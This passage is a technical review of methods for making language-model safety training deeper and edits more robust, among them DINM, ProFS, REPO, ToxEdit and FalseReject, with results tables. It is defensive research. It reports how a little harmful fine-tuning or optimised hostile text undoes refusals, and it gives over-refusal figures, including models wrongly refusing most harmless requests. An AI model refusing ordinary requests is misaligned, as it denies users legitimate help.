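A model can also start refusing too late to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues show a Mistral model trained with DPO starting to give steps for selling stolen art, then apologising and declining. They marked the answer unsafe. That answer did little harm, but a model that refuses only after 40 tokens of a more dangerous answer may already have given the important information.

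*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* extends the idea by inserting harmful text at arbitrarily late positions and training the model to recover from it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* also aims to complete the training at later positions.

### Protecting the first words during later training

Shallow alignment would also explain why a little further fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the first few tokens changed the most. They therefore designed a version of SFT that resists changes to those tokens. It multiplies the usual update for each token by a weight:

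$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{original}}(y_t)}\right)$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the training token more likely than the original model did. The researchers set β, which controls how quickly the weight shrinks, at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes twice as likely, its weight drops to 0.40 when β is 2, but only to 0.97 when β is 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content while largely keeping its old way of starting an answer.

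After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful instructions. The protected version did so for 3.2%, and its summaries were nearly as good (50.1 against 51.7). When the model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, protection lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% and reduced harmful answers only from 3.3% to 2.0%. The Gemma model hardly needed protection, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks left its rate of harmful answers below 3%.

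This method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because the company controls the loss function. The method can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and trains them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Putting a decision before the answer

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the opening words of an answer control the rest and try to make better use of them. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then commits to complying or refusing, and only then replies. They trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations in which hostile users spread a harmful request over several turns. In one version, a simple rule rewarded the model when its decision matched the known nature of the conversation. In another, a separate model judged the reply, and the model being trained could also choose to redirect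 the user safely.

The SFT and DPO models share the same training data, which makes this a useful comparison. The figures for safe answers are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and those for wrong refusals come from XSB, a test of over-refusal.

| Training | Llama 3.1: safe answers | Llama 3.1: wrong refusals | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
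| None added | 59.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 15.6% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 39.4% |
| Decision first, rule as reward | 90.4% | 54.4% | 93.4% | 56.8% |
| Decision first, judge as reward | 92.9% | 50.0% | 87.6% | 42.6% |

SFT helped both models, but many attacks still succeeded. Having the models decide first worked much better, though when the rule was used as the reward, both wrongly refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. Some of the gain came from the format itself, since instructing Qwen3-8B to assess and decide, with no further training, raised its safe answers from 46.1% to about 71%.

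Forcing the model's decision to be "refuse" made it reply safely every time, even before training, which confirms that a short early passage can control what follows. The remaining weakness is that the model can misjudge people's intentions. On MHJ, a set of attacks by human testers, the four trained versions answered safely only 59% to 75% of the time.

### Reasoned answers and over-refusal

Several of these repairs make a model more cautious, and a model may already refuse too much. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a training dataset of about 16,000 requests, in 44 categories, that look harmful but aren't. One language model wrote requests that seemed dangerous, a second judged whether they were, and several others tried to answer them. A request was kept only if at least one of those others refused it and a final check found it harmless.

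Each answer identifies a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the other and ends with advice to take care. The researchers hoped that training models to make this distinction would teach them to respond to context instead of alarming words.

FalseReject fine-tuned base models on 1,300 of its examples mixed with 12,000 general ones, and trained comparison models on general data alone. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own harmless test requests, and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench, a test from other researchers. Safety on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly, as did scores for general knowledge and mathematics.

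The effect on safety was much larger in models that learned to write out their reasoning. Llama-3-8B handled only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench safely after training on general reasoning data alone, but 100% when the training also included FalseReject's reasoning examples. The added requests were all meant to be harmless, so the model must have learned from the way the answers discussed possible harm.

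However, the scoring favours this style of answer, because Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer that avoids harmful content as a success for both harmful and harmless requests. A model that gave a careful partial answer to everything would score 100% on both tests. Near-perfect scores therefore show that the models rarely refused outright and rarely produced harmful content, but users with harmless questions might still get more warnings and less help than they wanted.

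Zhang and colleagues also report deeper alignment than in the official chat versions of three models, because divergence from the base model stayed high well beyond the first five tokens. They measured it over refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured it over harmful answers. High divergence partway through a refusal may only reflect a new writing style, so it is weak evidence of whether a model would abandon a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues' direct tests are more relevant, and in these, resistance to optimised text, harmful openings and a third kind of automated attack improved or stayed the same.

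### Erasing harmful representations word by word

Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO) is meant to remove what, under the bypass explanation, other methods leave behind. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of data as DPO, a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of each prompt, but they try to make the model's hidden states for the two continuations indistinguishable.

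To do this, the researchers attach a small classifier to the last layer. For every token, the classifier tries to tell from the hidden state whether the text is toxic, while training pushes the language model to make it fail. A second part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to those of a frozen copy:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{keep}} - (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{classifier}}$$

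Because of the minus sign, the language model's loss falls as the classifier's errors grow. The final hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so a model that reached the same state for toxic and harmless text would have no basis for continuing in a toxic way. Working token by token gave better results than averaging the hidden states over several tokens first, which spread the changes to harmless words.

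They compared REPO with DPO on the older task, before and after three attacks. The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better:

| Stage | GPT-2 medium: DPO | GPT-2 medium: REPO | Gemma-2B: DPO | Gemma-2B: REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| With optimised hostile text | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
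| With the detoxifying shift subtracted | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |
| After retraining on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |

Without an attack, REPO was only slightly better than DPO. Optimised hostile text made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model but had almost no effect on the REPO version. However, subtracting the average shift that detoxification had caused in GPT-2's hidden states brought back about a third of the lost toxicity with both methods.

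One comparison on GPT-2 small comes close to testing SFT. Training on the non-toxic continuations alone lowered toxicity from 0.512 to 0.445, while REPO lowered it to 0.191. At least for offensive wording, training on good text alone seems to work much less well than contrasting good text with bad.

REPO's internal changes also complicate the bypass explanation. REPO resisted attacks better than DPO, yet after both methods the value vectors most aligned with toxicity kept a cosine similarity very close to 1 with their originals. REPO changed the weights more overall, and the activations of toxic neurons much more. Near-identical value vectors are therefore not enough to show that a model will be easy to break, which weakens the inference that Wang and colleagues drew from their probe.

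Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO only on small base models, and only for toxic wording. Extending it to harmful requests may be difficult. They chose toxic and non-toxic continuations that were otherwise similar, so that the classifier would have to learn about toxicity. But a refusal and a set of criminal instructions differ in subject, length and structure as well as in harm, so a method that erased every difference between them might also erase knowledge the model needs for harmless questions.

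### The labelled data each repair needs

All of these methods still depend on somebody, or some model, having separated harmful material from harmless material:

| Repair | Safety data in the experiment | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 256 examples | A harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal |
| Protected first tokens | None | An already safe model to copy |
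| Decision before the answer | Multi-turn conversations | A label for the request behind each conversation |
| FalseReject | 1,300 examples | A request that only looks harmful and a reasoned answer |
| REPO | 24,576 pairs | A toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt |

Recovery examples should be the easiest addition for a developer who already has data like SafeEdit's, which include a safe and an unsafe answer to every prompt. A program could cut each unsafe answer short and join it to the refusal, without new labelling. Someone would need to check that the unsafe answers are in fact unsafe, because training a model to break off a good answer would encourage over-refusal.

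For FalseReject, language models wrote the requests and the answers, and people checked only the requests in the test set. The training data therefore required little human work, but it relies on the models to separate harmless requests that sound alarming from harmful ones. A harmful request included by mistake would come with a detailed answer, though one written to avoid the dangerous interpretation.

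The pairs for REPO also came from a model. Lee and colleagues originally made them for DPO by having GPT-2 write one continuation normally and another while steered towards toxicity. The steering relied on their probe, which was trained on a public collection of 561,808 already labelled comments. A developer who wanted similar pairs for fraud or weapons would first need a comparable labelled collection for those subjects.

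## Editing chosen parameters instead of retraining the model

If fine-tuning leaves harmful weights in place, a developer can try to find those weights and change them directly. Researchers first developed this approach, parameter editing, to correct facts. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT use the subject of a sentence, such as a city's name, to locate the weights to change. This doesn't work for an adversarial prompt, which may be long and have no clear subject. Whether an answer is harmful also depends on its whole meaning rather than on one name or phrase, so detoxification needs another way to decide what to edit.

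### How DINM chooses a layer

Wang and colleagues designed DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) to detoxify language models by editing chosen parameters. The name refers to the monitoring of a patient's nervous system during surgery. Dong and colleagues know of no other editing method that uses signs of toxicity to decide where to edit.

Each edit needs one adversarial prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, plus one ordinary question. A program runs the safe text and the unsafe text through the model and records the hidden state after every layer. It then picks the layer where the two hidden states are furthest apart:

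$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues call the value matrix of the chosen layer the toxic region. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, the chosen layer was layer 32, the last one, for all 1,350 test items. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which also has 32 layers, it was layer 29 for 1,147 items, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21.

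DINM may favour late layers partly because it measures distance between hidden states, which tend to grow in magnitude from layer to layer. This growth is exponential in several models, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

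Suppose that both hidden states have a magnitude of 10 at an early layer and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The distance between them is then 10. If both have a magnitude of 40 at a late layer and the angle is 30 degrees, the distance is 20.7. DINM would choose the late layer, even though the two hidden states point in more similar directions there. Dividing each distance by the magnitude of the hidden states would correct for this.

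Wang and colleagues call their method of locating toxicity relatively simple. *DSCD* (2025) proposes locating toxic regions separately for each token and reports that combining this approach with DINM improves detoxification.

### How DINM changes the chosen matrix

The program next trains the value matrix of the chosen layer and freezes all the other weights. The loss has two parts:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{keep}}$$

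$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\log P_{\text{new}}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X, S)$$

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid q, S)\big)$$

Here *X* is the adversarial prompt and *q* is the ordinary question. *S* is a short instruction that DINM adds to the end of every prompt, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The first part of the loss is the ordinary SFT loss. The second is a penalty that grows as the edited model's predictions for the ordinary question move away from the original model's. At each step, the program changes the matrix *W* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

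$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W L$$

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and DINM takes ten steps. DINM is therefore a form of fine-tuning that changes only one matrix and trains on only one example. *Adaptive Detoxification* also describes it as fine-tuning a layer. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the matrix contains 11,008 value vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 45 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

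The arithmetic of a single step helps to explain how one example can affect many other prompts. If a new prompt produces activations *m′* at the edited layer, a plain training step changes the output of the feed-forward block by:

$$\Delta = -\eta \sum_t (m' \cdot m_t)\,\delta_t$$

Here, $m_t$ is the activations at token *t* of the training example, and $-\delta_t$ is the direction in which the block's output should move to lower the loss. The product $m' \cdot m_t$ is large when the new prompt activates many of the same patterns as the training example, so the prompt gets much the same push towards a refusal.

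An ordinary request can get the same push if its activations are similar enough, so DINM penalizes divergence between the edited and original models. But the penalty covers only one ordinary question, and it has no influence on the first step, because the two models are still identical and the divergence is at its minimum.

Edits made for one kind of harm also worked on others. Wang and colleagues edited each model with an example from one of SafeEdit's nine categories, then tested it on adversarial prompts from the other eight that had drawn unsafe answers from the original model. LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered at least 73% of them safely for every pair of categories, and Mistral at least 95%. The researchers suggest that different kinds of harm activate the same region of the model, but a general tendency to apologise would produce the same result.

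### How much each part of DINM contributes

For each of the 1,350 test items, Wang and colleagues start from the original model, edit it with that item and test it on related prompts. The scores below therefore come from many separately edited models. All scores are percentages of safe answers. The average covers defence success and the four forms of defence generalisation. "Both new" means a new question in a new wrapping.

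| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: average | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: both new | Mistral-7B-v0.1: average | Mistral-7B-v0.1: both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.70 | 21.15 | 46.10 | 48.70 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 77.54 | 96.55 | 93.59 |
| Added instruction, no edit | 64.75 | 55.33 | 71.64 | 74.81 |
| Edit, no added instruction | 81.74 | 52.17 | 80.33 | 60.60 |
| No penalty | 89.96 | 76.67 | 97.40 | 93.37 |
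| Randomly chosen layer | 80.26 | 60.07 | 67.88 | 62.07 |

Much of DINM's success comes from the added instruction. When both the question and the prompt wrapped around it were new, the instruction alone worked better than the edit alone in both models. The two together worked much better than either alone, but the scores for full DINM do not measure the effect of editing by itself. A fair comparison with SFT would give the fine-tuned model the same instruction.

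According to Wang and colleagues, a more explicit instruction, which told the model to refuse unsafe requests, raised Mistral's average to 98.74% but reduced its average general performance by 11.17%.

The penalty contributed little, and both averages rose slightly without it. Removing it lowered Mistral's score on factual questions from 47.53 to 46.05 but raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's from 53.37 to 54.75. One ordinary question is evidently not enough to protect a model's general knowledge.

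Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that locating the toxic region matters a great deal. For Mistral, however, the randomly chosen layer was layer 1, at the opposite end of the model from layer 32. Editing layer 1 gave an average of 67.88%, lower than the instruction achieved without any edit. Layer 31 is a fairer comparison because it is next to the chosen layer, and editing it gave 77.57%, still far below the 96.55% for layer 32.

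Moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 raised the average only from 76.73% to 77.57%, while moving it one layer further raised it by 19 points. The researchers say that results improve as the edit gets closer to the toxic layer, but this pattern is strange if toxicity is concentrated in the last few layers.

Layer 32, the last layer, was the best of the four places tested for this kind of training, but that does not establish that harmful knowledge is stored there. It may instead work best because no later layer processes its output before the model calculates word probabilities, so a small change there directly affects which words the model generates.

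Small technical choices also had large effects. Programs often add filler tokens to make texts the same length. Placing these tokens at the start instead of the end during the edit lowered LLaMA2-7B-Chat's score on prompts whose two parts were both new from 77.54% to 62.15%. When Wang and colleagues edited Mistral with three randomly chosen examples in turn, its score on factual questions ranged from 36.56 to 47.53, depending on the example.

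### What DINM changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues examined DINM with the same probe they used on SFT and DPO, and they argue from the results that DINM partly erases the toxic region. After DINM, the measured toxicity of Mistral's chosen value matrix fell by 2.72%, and the activations entering the matrix, which had shifted after SFT and DPO, did not shift.

The absence of a shift follows from DINM's design. The activations entering a value matrix depend only on the text and the weights before it. DINM freezes those weights, so the activations for a given prompt must be the same before and after the edit. SFT and DPO change weights throughout the model, which almost inevitably alters the activations. SFT on all 4,050 SafeEdit training items would also produce zero shift if it trained only this matrix. The result therefore cannot show that DINM removes toxicity more thoroughly than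 SFT.

The 2.72% reduction is more informative, but small. By this measure, more than 97% of the toxicity remained in the matrix, although the edited Mistral answered more than 90% of adversarial prompts safely. The edit probably works mainly by making refusals more likely. DINM uses the unsafe answer only to choose a layer, not in the training loss.

### ProFS: removing directions from the weights

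ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) requires no training. Uppaal and colleagues calculate the new weights directly from a model's hidden states. They tested ProFS mainly on the older task of avoiding offensive language, using the pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that Lee and colleagues had made for DPO. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) presents ProFS as a representative example of editing without gradient descent.

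The method relies on a simple model of embeddings. An embedding here is one list of numbers that represents a whole text at a given layer. Uppaal and colleagues assume that the embeddings of a toxic text and its non-toxic partner are roughly:

$$x^+ = a^+\mu + Bf + c + \text{noise}$$

$$x^- = a^-\mu + c + \text{noise}$$

The vector μ is common to all text and reflects punctuation and frequent words such as "the". The context *c* is what the two texts are about, and *Bf* is the toxic part, a combination of a few directions. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels the context, and removing μ as well leaves only the toxic part and some noise.

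For each layer to be edited, the procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract each non-toxic embedding from its toxic partner, and make the differences the rows of a matrix $T_0$.
2. Average the non-toxic embeddings to get μ, and remove the part of each difference that points along μ:

$$T = T_0\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

3. Find the *k* main directions of the rows of *T*, called $v_1, \ldots, v_k$, with a standard method called singular value decomposition.
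4. Remove these directions from the value matrix:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top\right) W$$

The identity matrix *I* leaves a vector unchanged, so the last formula keeps everything in *W* except the parts that point along the chosen directions.

Here is an example with invented embeddings of only two numbers each:

| Pair | Non-toxic text | Toxic text | Difference | After removing the common direction |
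|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6) | (9, 13) | (1, 7) | (−3, 4) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 14) | (−2, 11) | (−6, 8) |

The average non-toxic embedding is (6, 4.5), which has direction (0.8, 0.6). The first difference, (1, 7), extends 1 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 5 units in this direction. Subtracting 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) from (1, 7) leaves (−3, 4). The same calculation turns the second difference into (−6, 8).

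Both results lie along the toxic direction *v* = (−0.6, 0.8). A value vector (1, 2) has a component of 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0.8 = 1 along *v*, so ProFS subtracts *v* once and gets (1.6, 1.2). The edited vector has no component along *v*, whatever its activation.

With two dimensions, removing the common direction leaves only one candidate for the toxic direction. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 dimensions, so researchers must choose how many directions to remove. Uppaal and colleagues looked up the words closest to each direction and found mostly swear words and insults for the first two, and subjects such as politics for the third and fourth. They removed two directions per layer from GPT-2 and ten from larger models. They warn that such methods are very sensitive to this choice, because a poor one can badly damage a model's other abilities.

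Without step 2, toxicity fell to 9.91%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from the original model's 29.70 to 94.89, and the model wrote nonsense. With step 2, perplexity rose only to 32.50.

The choice of layers also matters. Editing the last ten of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers worked best. Editing the first ten raised the model's toxicity score from 48.00% to 74.63%.

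### How ProFS compares with DPO

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 48.00% to 26.83%, while DPO, with 2,000 pairs, lowered it only to 36.36%. The gap was wider with 50 pairs, where ProFS reached 30.64% and DPO 47.38%. ProFS took 16 seconds with 500 pairs, compared with 187 for DPO. It did slightly more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text, with perplexity a little higher than the 29.86 measured after DPO.

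*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that ProFS with 500 pairs reduced toxicity more than SFT or DPO with 2,000. These results support the claim that editing needs less data than fine-tuning, at least for offensive wording.

The size of ProFS's advantage is less certain, because DPO may have performed unusually poorly. In this comparison, ProFS removed 44% of GPT-2 medium's toxicity and DPO removed 24%, but DPO removed 54% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used more data and a different scorer. More data might have helped DPO, although doubling the number of pairs from 500 to 1,000 made no difference in Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

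ProFS looks for toxic directions in each layer separately, whereas the later method in *GloSS over Toxicity* looks for directions that several layers share, and it reduced toxicity further. The shared directions generally occupied less than 1% of the hidden state's dimensions.

The procedure in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) collects candidate directions from every layer, keeps those that overlap most with toxic vocabulary, and combines them before editing the weights. Scoring directions by vocabulary suits insults, but it would probably miss instructions for fraud, which can consist entirely of polite words.

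### Which labelling errors matter

ProFS hardly suffers when someone swaps the labels within a pair, so that the toxic text counts as non-toxic and the other way round. Uppaal and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61% | 26.83% |
| 10% | 42.08% | 26.50% |
| 20% | 44.61% | 26.71% |
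| 30% | 45.84% | 26.81% |
| 40% | 47.98% | 27.31% |
| 50% | 51.40% | 28.15% |

With half the labels swapped, DPO left the model more toxic than it had been originally, while ProFS worked almost as well as before. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the sign of its difference, turning $t$ into $-t$. The directions that ProFS finds depend only on the sum of the products $t_i t_i^\top$, and the two minus signs cancel:

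$$(-t)(-t)^\top = t\,t^\top$$

In the two-dimensional example, (−3, 4) and (3, −4) lie on the same line, so ProFS would remove the same direction for either. DPO's result depends on the sign, because its first update averages signed differences, as Uppaal and colleagues show for a simplified model. Correct and swapped pairs therefore push the update in opposite directions and tend to cancel when there are equal numbers of each.

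The proof treats μ as fixed, but in practice μ is the average of the texts labelled non-toxic, so swapping labels changes it. The change is small in GPT-2 medium because the averages of the toxic and non-toxic texts point in nearly the same direction, but it may account for part of the rise from 26.83% to 28.15%.

Other labelling errors should matter more. If neither text in a pair is toxic, their difference reflects something else, such as subject or style. A few such pairs add only noise, and Uppaal and colleagues' data contained some. But if annotators consistently mistook a dialect for abuse, many of the differences would point from standard English to that dialect, and ProFS could remove the model's ability to write it. ProFS would remove the same direction even if the labels were swapped.

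Removing a direction regardless of sign could also cause trouble with harmful requests. In SafeEdit, the safe answers are refusals and the unsafe ones are instructions. If one direction separates the two, removing it might weaken the model's tendency to refuse as well as its tendency to comply.

For a related task, Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral-7B using 500 pairs of better and worse answers from a general preference dataset. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% after DPO. They also show the edited model declining two malicious requests, though one reply adds that the user could try and would probably succeed before getting caught. These replies are weak evidence that the model refuses reliably, and the win rate does not measure resistance to adversarial prompts.

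### Changing the patterns instead of the output

DINM and ProFS edit the value matrix. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, edit the stored patterns that decide how strongly each value vector is activated. They train a probe to recognise toxic text, then find the patterns that point most nearly in the opposite direction. For each such pattern *w*, they add a multiple of the probe *p*:

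$$w_{\text{edited}} = w + \alpha p$$

The edited patterns respond more strongly to toxic hidden states. This activates value vectors that usually stay inactive while the model writes toxic text, and these vectors move the hidden state away from toxicity. Editing 16,384 of the 352,256 patterns in LLaMA2-7B reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4% to 5.17%, while average performance on four tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 34.9.

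*Model Surgery* also tests how much the location of an edit matters. Adding the same probe to randomly chosen patterns reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 15.0%, achieving most of the reduction seen with the selected patterns. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful statements about social groups, the random edit lowered toxicity only from 79.1% to 74.5%, while editing the selected patterns lowered it to 39.9%. The choice of location therefore mattered much more on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts.

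Labelling errors did matter for SFT, which the study used as a comparison. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on comments labelled non-toxic in a public Jigsaw dataset, but some of those comments were abusive. The model learned to imitate these too, and its ToxiGen score rose from 79.1% to 86.7%. A probe trained on the same dataset still classified about 90% of test comments correctly, probably because a simple classifier learns the overall pattern and can tolerate a minority of errors.

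### ToxEdit: editing a copy of the matrix

An edit to the original value matrix affects every request, including harmless ones. ToxEdit, the method in *Adaptive Detoxification*, avoids this by training a copy of the matrix and leaving the original unchanged. A detector then selects which of the two the model uses.

The detector is a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two groups of points. It takes the hidden state *h* at the last token of the prompt and calculates:

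$$s = \text{sign}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets *w* and *b* so that *s* is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The researchers trained a detector at each layer on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, then kept the one that performed best on validation data. Detectors at layers 10 to 15 worked best and made almost no errors.

The copy $W^*$ starts out identical to the original matrix $W$. The program trains it for ten steps on a harmful prompt and a safe answer, using the ordinary SFT loss and an added safety instruction. It needs no penalty for changing ordinary answers, because ordinary requests should never reach the copy. With activations *m*, the output of the feed-forward block is then:

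$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} mW & \text{if } s = -1 \\ mW^* & \text{if } s = +1 \end{cases}$$

In an experiment testing the detector's contribution, the edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with the detector answered 98.55% of prompts safely on average across the four forms of defence generalisation. Its answers to harmless requests had an average similarity of 95.36 out of 100 to the original model's answers.

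When the researchers removed the detector and sent every request through the edited matrix, the share of safe answers rose slightly to 99.29%, but similarity fell to 6.71. The ten training steps had made the matrix almost useless for ordinary requests, so ToxEdit preserves the model's abilities only because the detector keeps those requests from passing through it.

The detector also needs labelled data, which DINM does not. At the 8.3 cents that Hakimi and colleagues paid for a human label, 6,000 labels would cost about 500 dollars, though a developer who takes prompts from an existing benchmark already knows which are harmful. A detector trained on only 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other sources kept the rate of safe answers near 100%, but similarity on harmless requests fell to about 65.

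The variety of the prompts matters more for safety. Leaving adversarial prompts out of the detector's training data reduced the share of safe answers to new questions in new adversarial prompts from 98.74% to 74.40%. The detector faces the same difficulty as SFT, because it has to recognise harmful requests in forms that its training data did not include.

ToxEdit is designed to bypass the toxic region and does not remove harmful weights. Wang and colleagues criticise SFT and DPO for bypassing the region in this way. If the detector classifies a harmful prompt as harmless, the prompt goes through the original matrix and the edit offers no protection.

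## Checking an edited model before trusting it

A safety classifier passes any answer in which it finds nothing harmful, so an edited model can score well by refusing harmful requests or by writing nonsense. Dong and colleagues call the second case pseudo-detoxification, since the answer counts as safe only because the model no longer writes coherently. In their example, a model asked for help with a theft repeats the word "Car".

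Wang and colleagues had already acknowledged that DINM often makes a model repeat sentences. Their safety scores ignore this, but they also report a fluency score, which *Adaptive Detoxification* defines as:

$$\text{fluency} = -\sum_k P(k) \log_2 P(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of phrase *k* among all the short phrases in an answer. An answer that repeats one phrase scores 0, and one with 64 different phrases scores 6. After DINM, the fluency of LLaMA2-7B-Chat's answers to malicious prompts fell from 6.66 to 5.28. This drop is hard to interpret because a short, sensible refusal with 16 different phrases would score only 4.

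### A repetition detector beside the safety judge

Dong and colleagues looked for repetition directly. They edited six open models of seven or eight billion weights with two methods, DINM and FT-M. Both methods fine-tune chosen weights on an adversarial prompt and a safe answer. DINM uses signs of toxicity to choose a single layer and trains that layer's value matrix, while FT-M chooses weights without using those signs. A language model judged whether each answer was safe, and a separate program checked it for repetition.

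The program flags an answer if a single token dominates it, if repeated sequences of tokens cover most of it, or if it ends in a loop of nearly identical tokens. The researchers designed the program to catch only extreme cases, so natural repetition rarely triggers it. It misses fluent nonsense and answers to the wrong question, so it probably undercounts broken answers.

In the first experiment, the researchers edited each model with DINM at a learning rate of 0.0005 for ten steps and tested it on 50 items from SafeEdit. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B wrote almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition, and it too became repetitive when edited with FT-M. Fifty items are too few to rule out occasional repetition, because a model that repeats itself in none of 50 answers could still have a true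 repetition rate of almost 6%.

### How strong an edit should be

Raising the learning rate or the number of steps makes an edit stronger. Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, with 1 to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition. With DINM on Mistral-7B, high rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but made the output highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe answers declined gradually as repetition rose, then levelled off before the model was safe.

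The researchers therefore replaced defence success with a count of failures, which adds repetitive answers to unsafe ones. The invented figures below, for 50 prompts, show how much this can change the choice of edit:

| Edit | Unsafe | Repetitive | Share scored as safe | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 1 | 60% | 21 |
| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 88% | 11 |
| Strong | 0 | 45 | 100% | 45 |

A developer who looked only at the safety score would choose the strong edit, which leaves the model with five usable answers.

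Dong and colleagues used the failure count to choose each model's learning rate and number of steps, and kept these settings in their later experiments. The table gives the settings for DINM and the results of the first experiment and a later one in which they made ten edits in sequence.

| Model | First experiment | Chosen learning rate | Chosen steps | Ten edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
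| Llama2-7B | Repetition | 0.0001 | 14 | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama3-8B | Almost all repetition | 0.00005 | 6 | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | Almost all repetition | 0.00005 | 2 | Severe repetition |
| Ministral-8B | Almost all repetition | 0.00005 | 12 | More unsafe answers |
| Qwen2-7B | No noticeable repetition | 0.0005 | 13 | Worse after more than eight edits |
| Qwen3-8B | Repetition | 0.0005 | 13 | Severe repetition |

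The chosen learning rates differ by a factor of ten between models, so a setting that suits one model can ruin another. The settings for Qwen3-8B edit the model more strongly than those that caused repetition in the first experiment, so even the best compromise for this model probably included some broken answers.

Good settings may not work as well on new prompts either. When the researchers tested the models on 100 items, 40 of them from a second benchmark, LinguaSafe, the English results differed from those they had seen while choosing the settings. They conclude that an edit's effectiveness can drop substantially on different data. A developer should therefore choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another.

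### Ten edits to the same model

SafeEdit's usual procedure restores the original model after every edit, but a developer who discovers a new attack each month would keep editing the same model. To imitate this, Dong and colleagues drew ten harmful items at random from SafeEdit and used DINM to edit each model on them one after another. They tested the model on all ten items after every edit. If the edits worked well together, the number of failures should never have risen.

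Only Llama2-7B met that standard. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became highly repetitive. Ministral-8B kept writing normally, but its edits interfered with one another and it gave more unsafe answers. A few edits also made Qwen2-7B safer on items it had not yet been edited on, but its results deteriorated after more than eight edits.

Part of the explanation may be that successive edits add up to one very strong edit. Ten edits of six steps each gave Llama3-8B 60 training steps, four times as many as the longest single edit the researchers had tried. Settings that are safe for a single edit may therefore be too strong when ten edits are applied in succession.

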